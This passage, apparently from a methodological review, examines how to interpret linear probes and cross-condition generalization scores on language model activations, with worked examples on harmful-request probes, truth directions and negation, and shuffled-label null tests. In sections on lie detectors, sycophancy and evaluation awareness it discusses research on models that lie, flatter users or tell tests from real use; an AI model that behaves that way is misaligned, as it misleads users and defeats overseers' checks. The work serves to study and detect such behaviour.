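| Length | Prompts in one context have an extra clause | A later final position, and less weight for each word in an average |
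| Punctuation | One context ends in an exclamation mark | The vector of that mark |
| Negation | Unrewarded prompts contain "does not pay" | The vector of "not" |
| Position | The key word comes early in one context and late in the other | Whatever the model encodes about position |
| Word frequency | One context uses rare names | Any component that the vectors of rare words share |
| Output word | The model is about to answer "left" | A higher score for "left" in the output layer |

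The output word is easy to miss because it does not appear in the prompt. A language model scores each possible next word y by the inner product u(y) · h, where h is the final activation vector and u(y) is the word's unembedding. So (u(left) − u(right)) · h is positive in conditions where "left" scores higher than "right" and negative where "right" scores higher. The output layer therefore provides a single linear rule that decodes the response in every condition. In a task such as Zeng and Wang's, with activations recorded just before the answer, a high score for response in the last layers could mean only that the model is about to produce that response.

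The same issue arises when a study keeps the word out of the input. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", preceded by example descriptions paired with their words. They recorded the vector from which the model predicts "moon". The relations among these concept vectors hardly depended on the examples, and the arrangement with 24 examples had an alignment of 0.97 with the one for 120.

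Xu and colleagues take this stability as a sign of abstraction. But with 24 examples the model also predicted the intended word for 89 percent of the descriptions, so vectors that encoded only the upcoming word would be stable too. Another of their experiments suggests a way to test this. When the only example paired the query's description with an arbitrary label, such as a capital letter, the model repeated the label. If the concept vectors kept their arrangement in such prompts, the output word could not explain the stability.

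### Why the effect outlasts the first layer

Fixed word vectors describe a model's input, and one might expect dozens of layers to erase them. The architecture makes this less likely. A transformer keeps a running vector at each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the vector at position t after layer l as

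h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the vector at its own position. Adding up the first L layers gives

h(t, L) = e(wₜ) + Σ [Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)], summed over l = 1 to L

so the vector of the word at position t is still a term in the sum at every depth. Later layers can outweigh it, or cancel it by adding its opposite, but it does not disappear by default.

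In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at a word depends only on that word and the words before it. If every prompt for context 1 opens with "Monday", the activation at that position is identical in all of them, at every layer. The average activation over each whole prompt therefore includes this same vector.

Many studies instead record the last position, where all prompts may have the same token, such as a colon. The cue gets there through attention. An attention head adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from earlier positions:

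Σⱼ αⱼ W h(j)

If the weights and the other positions' vectors stay fixed, replacing "Monday" with "Friday" at position k changes this sum by αₖ W δ, where δ is now the difference between the two vectors at that position. The weight αₖ may be larger in tea prompts than in coffee prompts, but this changes only the length of the shift. PS doesn't depend on length, so it remains 1. In a real model the replacement also changes the attention weights, and the MLPs mix information from several words, so the coding directions are only roughly parallel.

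### Harmful requests recognized by their phrasing

Several research groups have proposed detecting harmful requests with probes, which are linear classifiers on a model's hidden layers. To test how well such probes generalize, Wang and colleagues trained them on the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each time using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes classified over 98 percent of held-out prompts from the same datasets correctly, but they recognized between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful prompts in two new collections.

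A text classifier that only counts words and short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, with accuracies of 84 to 100 percent, mostly above 95. To test what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes follow instructional phrasing. The probes also classified as harmful 40 to 80 percent of safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process.

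The bread prompts are the strongest evidence here because they share almost nothing with the harmful originals except phrasing. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence because the probes had already labelled most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless, so they might label any unfamiliar text that way. Testing the probes on paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would show whether the probes responded to the missing phrasing or to novelty.

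The collapse on new datasets also has two possible causes, because accuracy depends on both the boundary's direction and its position. Harmful prompts from a new source may still score higher than harmless ones but fall below the old threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19 to 34 percent in another, although the probes still ranked the second dataset's unsafe prompts above its safe ones more often than chance. CCGP is also sensitive to the boundary's position, because it applies a fixed boundary to new conditions.

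Tsatsos reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. It needs no threshold, and chance is 0.5. The probes came from four base models in the Llama and Qwen families. They were trained on XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. Each test used a type of prompt left out of training, together with its counterpart.

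| Test set | Length alone | Best text classifier | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, left-out prompt types | 0.508 | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 |
| OR-Bench, a different source | – | 0.640 | 0.669 to 0.840 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly use more information than the text classifier. On OR-Bench, whose safe prompts sound harmful for other reasons, their advantage shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flag 29 to 42 percent of those safe prompts. The XSTest margin is also only partial evidence of abstraction, because a probe could beat the text classifier through word meaning alone. The text classifier learned from about 400 prompts, too few to show which words are similar to "person", while a language model's word vectors already contain such similarities.

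Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison for three models with probes on the first, middle and last layers. At every depth, accuracy was at least 94 percent on the familiar datasets and below 50 percent on new harmful prompts. The residual stream may help explain this result, since it could carry a surface cue from the first layer to the last, although probes at different depths could also rely on different cues.

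A model may represent a variable even if a probe for it follows surface cues. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. These prompts came from the same kind of datasets that word counts can separate, so the task may have been easy for the models too. Still, training fits a classifier to whatever best separates its training data, so an abstract signal can go unused when a surface cue works equally well.

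### Parallel phrases that are neighbours

Sometimes the cue lies outside the wording. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3 models represent analogies. One task used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert had marked phrases that mirror each other, such as "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded". Given one phrase, a scoring method had to rank other phrases from the same sermon by how well they paralleled it. The metric, mean average precision (MAP), is 1 if every true parallel ranks above every other candidate.

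| Information used to rank the phrases | MAP |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the two phrases' activation vectors | 0.889 |
| Linear probe on the activation vectors | 0.915 |
| Small neural network on the activation vectors | 0.928 |
| Distance between the phrases in the text | 0.984 |
| Distance and activation vectors together | 0.985 |

Distance in the text alone beat every method that used only activations, and adding activations to it made no measurable difference. Augustine's parallel phrases are usually close together, while the other candidates came from anywhere else in the sermon. Without the distance baseline, a MAP of 0.93 would have looked like strong evidence that a one-billion-parameter model represents rhetorical form.

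McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that nearness dominates, but they still conclude that rhetorical parallelism is "strongly encoded", because the model's MAP was 0.93 with a probe and only 0.18 when they prompted it to rank the phrases. The two figures are not comparable. They shuffled the candidates in the prompt to remove positional cues, but took the activations from the whole sermon in its original order. The gap may therefore reflect the missing cue as much as any information that the model encodes but does not use when prompted.

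The same study had a second task, matching short stories that illustrate the same proverb. The stories are separate texts, so distance could not help, and the best probe reached a MAP of only 0.35. This task is also harder, which may explain part of the difference. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 on the sermons but 0.82 on the stories.

### Word meaning is learned too

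One objection to lexical explanations is that they dismiss generalizations the network has learned. The vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are similar because the network learned from many sentences that people use the two words in similar ways. A direction that separates weekdays from months reflects that generalization.

Xu and colleagues used FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, to assign object concepts to categories such as animals or food. They assigned 77.9 percent correctly, compared with 90.6 percent using concept vectors from Llama 3. The correlation with human ratings of how similar two concepts are was 0.46 for FastText and 0.78 for Llama 3. Fixed word vectors thus capture much of the category structure, although Llama 3's vectors capture more. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from processing the description, since FastText is a separate and simpler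 system. Llama 3's own word embeddings would be a closer baseline.

The reply succeeds only for some claims. Similar vectors for animal words support the claim that a model has learned the category "animal", but not the claim that it has inferred from a series of trials which hidden rules are in force, because the model would have the same vectors even if it had inferred nothing.

### Where the two accounts predict different scores

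A layer may only add up word vectors (the lexical account), or it may represent the variable's value however the prompt expresses it (the abstract account). In many experiments both accounts predict a high CCGP, so the score can't be used to distinguish between them.

| Test conditions | Lexical account | Abstract account |
|---|---|---|
| Same cue words as in training | High | High |
| New words with vectors similar to the old ones | High | High |
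| New words with unrelated vectors | About 0.5 | High |
| The same words for both values, in a different order | 0.5 | High |
| Words that usually go with the other value | Below 0.5 | High |
| A value that depends on a combination of words | 0 for two crossed words | High |

Existing data distinguish the accounts most sharply when the words are misleading. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) classified requests to an AI assistant by three binary properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world. They trained probes on all eight resulting classes, so their scores are decoding accuracies, not CCGP. On ordinary requests, the probes got all three properties right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 86 percent for classifiers that used only the text.

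They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one of them, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the assistant should look up live data, but the request already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes got all three properties right 58 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 39 percent for the text classifiers.

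On the 70 requests with misleading wording about calculation, the two text classifiers based on word and character counts scored 44 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, as the lexical account predicts. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 67 percent, down from 97 percent on ordinary requests. The probe therefore uses something that the counts miss, but it is also sensitive to wording. The best text-based classifier, which used sentence embeddings, scored 56 percent, getting only eight fewer requests right than the probe.

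The probe did best at detecting whether a request changes anything in the world, scoring 97 percent even when the wording was misleading. Choo and colleagues define this property by the explicit verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user means to book one. When the label itself depends on particular words, both accounts predict a high score.

Negation can be used to test how a layer combines words. Of the sentences "The lamp is on", "The lamp is off", "The lamp is not on" and "The lamp is not off", the first and last describe a lit lamp, so whether the lamp is lit is an exclusive-or of two words. If the layer only adds word vectors, the four sentences form a parallelogram with the lit lamps at opposite corners. PS is then exactly −1, and CCGP is 0 as long as the two shifts are roughly perpendicular. If the layer represents the state of the lamp, both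 scores should be high. High decoding accuracy would not be enough to show that the layer represents this state, because accuracy would also be high if the four sentences lay at unrelated points.

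## Choosing which conditions to hold out

CCGP tests generalization only over what differs between the training and test conditions. If all prompts share a template, for example, a high score is no evidence that the classifier would work with another template. The choice of test conditions therefore determines which explanations a score can rule out. It can also change the score itself, since the same layer can score 1 under one choice and 0 under another.

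### From new trials to reversed cues

Researchers looking for a "truth direction" in language models train classifiers on the activations of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A classifier might succeed by learning particular names, if some countries appear mostly in true statements. It might instead learn match, meaning whether the city and the country belong together, or it might learn truth. The table shows how each of these classifiers would do after training on affirmative statements (those without "not").

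| What is new in the test | Example | Names | Match | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | More statements from the training conditions | High | High | High |
| Combinations of known values | A known city and a known country, never paired in training | High | High | High |
| Words | "The city of Bhopal is in India." | About 0.5 | High | High |
| Template | "Is the following correct? The city of Bhopal is in India. Answer:" | About 0.5 | High | High |
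| Topic or language | "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'." | About 0.5 | High | High |
| Direction of a cue | "The city of Bhopal is not in India." | About 0.5 | Near 0 | High |

Testing on new trials gives ordinary decoding accuracy. CCGP usually tests new combinations, because each value in a left-out condition has normally occurred in training alongside other values. Only the last row separates match from truth, because negation reverses the relation between them and a classifier that has learned match gets every negated statement wrong.

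The order of the rows is only a rough guide to difficulty. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared bare statements with the same statements inside a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions from the two formats were nearly perpendicular in much of Llama 3.1 8B. But directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned. Swapping one question for another is therefore an easy test, while switching from bare statements to questions can be harder than changing the topic.

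### Truth crossed with negation

A crossed design includes every combination of its variables. Crossing truth with negation gives four conditions:

| Statement | Negated | Names match | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | No | No | No |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | Yes | Yes | No |

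Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activations of such statements with two directions. In slightly simpler notation, their approximation is

activation ≈ μ + τg + τpk

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and μ is the mean for that topic and polarity. The vector g is a general truth direction. The product τp is +1 exactly when the names match, so k is in effect a match direction, although Bürger and colleagues call it the polarity-sensitive truth direction.

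For affirmative statements, the coding direction for truth is 2(g + k). For negated statements it is 2(g − k). The inner product of the two is

4(g + k) · (g − k) = 4(|g|² − |k|²)

When there is little noise, a classifier that follows the line between the two training means gets negated statements right if g is longer than k, and wrong if k is longer. The same formula applies whenever a surface cue agrees with the label in training and opposes it in the test. A score near 0 then means that the cue shifts the activations more than the variable does, but the layer may still represent the variable.

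Suppose g and k are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. Subtracting μ has removed any shift caused by the word "not" itself. The four splits then give the following results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier mainly learns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Match | 0 |
| Negated statements | Affirmative statements | Mismatch | 0 |
| Matching names | Non-matching names | Truth | 1 |
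| Non-matching names | Matching names | Truth | 1 |

Averaged over the splits, CCGP is 0.5, the same as the average for randomly placed conditions, although no single split scored near 0.5. Without the subtraction, the splits by match would also be at risk. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" differ in the word "not", and a classifier that learned this word would get both test conditions wrong.

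PS depends on the pairing in the same way. Pairing statements of the same polarity gives a PS of −0.6. Pairing statements with the same match gives exactly 1, and this is the only value kept under the 2020 definition because it takes the best pairing. Truth can therefore have a PS of 1 even when transfer from affirmative to negated statements fails completely.

Scores far below chance can help identify what a classifier has learned. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) simulated neurons that respond strongly only to the exclusive-or of one object's colour and another object's shape. This exclusive-or predicted reward. Colour and shape each scored below chance because a classifier trained on either one learns reward instead and reverses the labels of the test conditions.

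### How many conditions to train on

Adding a second topic to the truth and negation design gives eight conditions. Suppose their centroids, after the same correction for the word "not", form a box with edges of length 1 for truth, 2 for match and 0.5 for topic. With little noise and a widest-margin classifier, the score depends heavily on the number of training conditions per side.

| Training conditions per side | Number of splits | CCGP | Worst split |
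|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

The usual 16 splits train on three conditions per side, so the true and the false training examples each include both affirmative and negated statements. These splits never test transfer to a polarity missing from training. Two of the 36 splits with two conditions per side do test it. Both score 0, which is easy to miss because the mean over all 36 is 0.94.

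Training on more conditions also gives a better estimate of the shared direction. Let δ again be the difference between the averages of the two sides, and s the typical length of a condition's deviation from its side's average. If the deviations point in unrelated directions, the cosine between δ and the direction estimated from m conditions per side is about

|δ| / √(|δ|² + 2s²/m)

When s equals |δ|, this is 0.58 for one condition, 0.71 for two and 0.77 for three. A low score after training on one condition may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the common direction rather than its absence.

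How many conditions to train on depends on the claim. Training on three conditions per side suits the claim that a single rule works across the design, but testing whether a rule learned from affirmative statements carries over to negated ones requires a split with no negated statements in training. In either case, a study should list each split's score alongside the values missing from its training data, and report the worst score as well as the mean. The worst of 36 noisy scores will be low by chance, so the study should compare it with the worst score in null data.

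Worst scores are comparable between models only if the models were tested on the same conditions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie-detection probes on up to three types of lie they weren't trained on. The dataset has all three types for the Llama model, two each for Mistral and Qwen, and only one for Gemma, so the Gemma probe has fewer chances to fail.

### Truth directions across negation and across tasks

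The choice of split started the debate about truth directions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, evaluated two published methods for detecting truth from activations and reported that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". One method, a classifier by Azaria and Mitchell, was trained only on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

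*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examines one such feature, the probability the model assigns to the text. For LLaMA 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. This makes sense because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in".

Training probes on statements about cities and their negations, instead of the city statements alone, improved average accuracy on other datasets. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish translations, so it partly reflects exposure to "not" in training. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although both differ greatly in structure from the other datasets.

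Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly classified over 95 percent of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The number and Spanish datasets share neither topic nor template, but this split doesn't rule out that the probes detect plausibility. Truth and log probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, and probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text also did well on them. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is reversed, so results on those datasets are much better evidence that the models represent more than plausibility.

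Bürger and colleagues explained the earlier failure with two directions, one general and one polarity-sensitive. They estimated these directions from affirmative and negated statements on all topics but one, then tested them on the topic left out. The AUC along the general direction was close to 1 for both polarities. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked for German translations and for statements joined by "and" or "or", neither of which was in the training data. These results test generalization to new topics, languages and sentence forms, but not to a new polarity, because the training data included both.

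Their result came only from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. Poulis and colleagues examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that transfer changes with depth. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUC of about 0 on their negations. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more, and the probes transferred well. This agrees with the formula, in which transfer depends on which vector is longer. It also suggests that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

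Transfer between conditions depends on the model as well as the layer. Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions in LLaMA 2 13B but along a common direction in the 70B version. For negation, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

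Transfer across negation does not guarantee transfer across tasks. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on simple facts did much worse on these. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The layer therefore contained some linearly readable information about truth that the transferred probe did not capture. The five-city statements are also longer, which could contribute to the failure.

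Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The same probes were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all domains performed well on each, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though transfer between some pairs of domains is poor.

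They are right that failed transfer does not rule out a common direction, but joint training sets a low bar for showing that one exists. Let v₁ to vₙ be the coding directions for truth in n domains. If they are linearly independent, some vector w satisfies

w · vᵢ = 1 for every domain i

so w ranks true statements above false ones in every domain, even if the coding directions are all perpendicular to each other. With four perpendicular directions of equal length, such a probe keeps half the separation that each domain's own direction provides, which is plenty when noise is small. Leaving out a whole domain from the joint training would test whether the directions have anything in common. The transfer between single domains is better evidence for this.

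In another of their datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as the lie because it violates the user's expectation. A probe trained with these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. With its sign reversed, the probe ranks true statements above false ones about 72 percent of the time, so it seems to track factual truth to some extent. The low score comes partly from the reversed labels.

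The angle between two probes can also be a poor guide to how well they transfer. Ying and colleagues report that their data have an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192, so most components of a probe's weight vector hardly affect its output. Ordinary cosines between probes explained 56 percent of the variance in transfer scores, while cosines that weighted each direction by the variance of the test data explained 98 percent. Nearly perpendicular probes, such as those Poulis and colleagues found for different templates, may therefore still transfer if they agree along the few directions in which the data vary.

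### Evaluation awareness or prompt format

Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Several studies have claimed to find it with probes that separate benchmark questions from chat messages. But benchmark questions also differ in format, often having a fixed layout and lettered answers. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) therefore varies context and format independently.

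The ordinary tests came from three benchmarks and the ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. For requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions. For casual tests, she used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified as evaluation by probes on layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

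| Probe trained on | Benchmark tests | Casual tests | Casual requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four conditions | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe, in the upper row, classified only about 3 percent of the two new kinds of prompt correctly, because its output depends on format rather than context. Neither length nor tone explains this result. Devbunova matched the lengths of the training prompts, and the probe still classified almost all casual requests as requests after they were rewritten in a formal academic tone.

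The labels for the new conditions are less certain. The opening line of a dialogue may contain no sign that it is part of a test, and a request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like one. Devbunova acknowledges that some of her conditions are proxies and does not claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

The evidence does not support her further conclusion that training on all four conditions lets a probe learn the underlying context, or the similar claim in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) that this recovers "a genuine context signal". The lower row comes from new prompts in conditions the probe had already seen, where even four unstructured centroids would allow high scores. The probe could have learned to tell original benchmark questions from DeepSeek's rewrites, and MuTual lines from ShareGPT messages, with nothing common to both distinctions. Training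 on the two benchmark-format conditions and testing on the two casual ones, then reversing the roles, would be a better test, but neither of her training regimes includes this split.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead removes the format difference from training. Its probe is trained on 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and tested on four separate datasets. One prompt in each pair is worded as a test and the other as a user's request. Matching prevents the probe from learning format, but it could still learn words such as "benchmark". To show that it has learned more, the held-out prompts would have to imply an evaluation without using those words.

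### Leakage through shared prompts and blocks

Sometimes the training and test conditions differ in every design variable but still share text that reveals the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a persona such as a flat-earther. True answers always came after the assistant's instructions and false answers always came after a persona's, so the instructions alone revealed the label. They then placed both kinds of answer after the persona's instructions. The table gives AUCs for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. It also covers a further test in which the correct answer violates a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it.

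| Probe's training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own dataset | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first two rows, the instructions in the training data also correlated with the label, and both probes fell below chance when the test instructions were the same for both labels. The probe in the third row was trained on replies to identical prompts, and its score hardly changed, which suggests leakage in the first two. But when the instructions assign a persona, the true answer is also less probable and follows the instructions less closely, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

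The perfect score in the last column is not very surprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, because the training data for that probe already included correct answers that disobey instructions. Tests that reverse a few known cues may also miss others. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up-question probe was nearly perfect on three reversed-cue tests but had an AUC of 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's instructions. Cooney (2026), who developed that probe, also found in *Did you lie?* that detectors based on activations did much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie.

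The same problem arises with blocks of trials in one long prompt. In a game such as Zeng and Wang's, the hidden context stays the same throughout a block, and trials from all four of that context's conditions alternate within its blocks. Leaving out "context 1, response left, outcome high" removes those trials from training, but neighbouring trials from the same blocks remain. If activations contain anything specific to a block, such as traces of its recent trials or its position in the prompt, a classifier can pass the test by learning which blocks belong to context 1.

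Suppose that the layer does not represent context at all. Each trial's activation instead contains a vector specific to its block, with length B and a random direction, plus noise with standard deviation σ. If there are many units and n blocks of each context, and the other variables have no effect, a classifier trained on some conditions labels trials from the left-out conditions with an accuracy of about

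Φ(B / (σ√(2n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With B = 5σ and four blocks per context, accuracy is 0.96. With 50 blocks per context it falls to 0.69, because the block vectors average out. In trials from new blocks it is 0.5 on average, however many blocks the training included.

PS has the same weakness. All conditions of a context share the same average block vector, so the coding directions between the two contexts are parallel. A researcher can correct CCGP by testing only on left-out conditions from left-out blocks, and PS by computing the two coding directions in each cosine from different blocks. Both corrections preserve genuine context information because it recurs in every block of the same context.

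Held-out blocks from the same prompt are still not fully independent, because the model can attend to earlier blocks with the same words and rules. Holding out whole prompts with new made-up words is a stricter test. The order of contexts should also vary between prompts, or position in the text will correlate with the label in the held-out prompts too.

### What an above-chance score rules out

Neuroscientists have for years used a method related to CCGP called cross-classification, in which they train a classifier in one context and test it in another. For example, they might train it to distinguish male from female faces using brain scans of people viewing the faces from the front, then test it on scans of people viewing faces from the side. Above-chance accuracy is usually taken to show an invariant representation. Soto and Narasiwodeyar, in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding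 tests*, object to this conclusion because the null hypothesis is that the representation is completely specific to its context. Rejecting it leaves open anything from slight overlap to complete invariance.

They recommend a second test whose null hypothesis is invariance. It can check whether accuracy drops between contexts or, more sensitively, whether the distribution of the classifier's raw outputs changes.

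| | No significant evidence against invariance | Significant evidence against invariance |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross-classification above chance** | Closer to invariant | Inconclusive |
| **Cross-classification not above chance** | Inconclusive | Closer to context-specific |

For example, cross-classification of their own brain-scan data suggested that the codes for a stimulus's position and orientation in the primary visual cortex each tolerated changes in the other, even though the two codes are known to depend on each other. This happened partly because each point in a brain scan pools many neurons, which can hide differences between contexts. Researchers can record a language model's activations directly, so this problem arises only if they choose to pool activations, for instance by averaging over a whole prompt, but the logical objection applies whether or not they pool.

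CCGP is a graded score, so there is no need to treat everything above chance as invariance. A score of 0.95 is better evidence of a shared code than 0.6 when the splits, noise and number of training conditions are the same. But accuracy stops being informative when conditions are far apart. Suppose two test centroids are 20 noise standard deviations apart and their coding direction is at 75 degrees to the one the classifier learned. If the boundary passes midway between them, the classifier still gets 99.5 percent of test trials right, so a test for a drop in accuracy would probably miss the change. The change would be visible in the classifier's raw outputs, because the distance between their two averages has shrunk to about a quarter, and in the cosine between the coding directions, which is 0.26.

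## Shuffled-label nulls and what each one tests

A CCGP of 0.7 is hard to interpret without the scores the same analysis gives when the variable plays no part. The easiest way to get them is to shuffle labels and repeat the analysis many times. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. Its meaning depends on what the researcher shuffled.

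| What the researcher shuffles | Null hypothesis | What survives | What the shuffle destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels across trials | A trial's activation vector does not depend on its condition | Every activation vector, with the correlations between units | All differences between conditions |
| Labels across trials, separately for each unit | No unit's activity depends on the condition | Each unit's own distribution of values | Differences between conditions and correlations between units |
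| Partners across a dichotomy | It makes no difference which condition is paired with which | The two groups of conditions | The match between individual conditions |
| Labels of whole conditions | The variable is unrelated to how the conditions are arranged | All centroids and the noise around them | Only the link between variable and conditions |

### Shuffling trials is too easy a test for CCGP

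Bernardi and colleagues tested decoding accuracy by assigning every trial to a random condition and repeating the whole analysis. Zeng and Wang shuffled the two class labels instead. Either shuffle is a suitable null for decoding accuracy, which measures whether trials carry any information about the variable.

The same shuffle gives CCGP a very low significance threshold. A shuffled "condition" of n trials is a random sample of the whole dataset, so its centroid differs from the overall mean only by sampling error, which is 1/√n of the spread of single trials. The classifier therefore has almost nothing to learn, and its scores cluster around 0.5. Their standard deviation is about 0.19/√n, by the earlier calculation for random centroids. With 100 trials per condition, this is about 0.02, so any CCGP above 0.53 is significant at the 5 percent level.

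When the noise is small, the scores of eight randomly placed centroids have a much wider spread, and about 40 percent of such arrangements would pass the test. Running more prompts makes the test worse, because the threshold moves towards 0.5 until half of all random arrangements count as significant. Bernardi et al. and Zeng & Wang therefore compare CCGP with nulls that keep the conditions separable.

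In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who steered an avatar to chase prey on a screen. They trained a classifier to tell left from right using activity sorted by the avatar's position, then tested it on activity sorted by the prey's position, where it scored 0.73. They built the null by shuffling the left and right labels. Beating that null shows that the activity is related to left and right, but two unrelated coding directions could often beat it too. They also report p < 0.001 from 500 shuffles, which cannot support a p-value below 1/501, or about 0.002.

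### Shuffling each unit separately

For PS, Bernardi and colleagues permuted the condition labels across trials separately for each neuron, keeping the number of trials per condition. This preserves little besides each neuron's own distribution of firing rates. Because they had recorded few of the neurons at the same time, they had little information about how the neurons varied together for the shuffle to destroy.

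A language model's units are all recorded together, and their correlations determine the effective dimension, which sets how much PS varies by chance. In a layer with 4,096 units but an effective dimension of 10, the null scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, so a PS of 0.2 is unremarkable. Shuffling each unit separately removes these correlations and raises the effective dimension to nearly 4,096. The standard deviation then falls to 0.006, which makes the same PS look highly significant.

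Shuffling whole activation vectors avoids most of this problem. PS ignores the lengths of the coding directions, so it doesn't matter that the shuffled centroids lie close together. But the shuffled centroids scatter in the same directions as single trials. Real centroids may vary along fewer directions, in which case the null is still too narrow. Bernardi and colleagues computed a shuffle null and a geometric null for their scores and reported whichever had the larger standard deviation. This was the shuffle null for PS and the geometric null for CCGP.

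### Re-matching the pairs

Word analogies raise a similar question. If "Paris" minus "France" is parallel to "Beijing" minus "China", the vectors may encode the relation between a country and its capital, or they may just place capitals in one region and countries in another. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) separated these possibilities by keeping the first word of each pair and shuffling the second words, which produces pairs such as France and Beijing.

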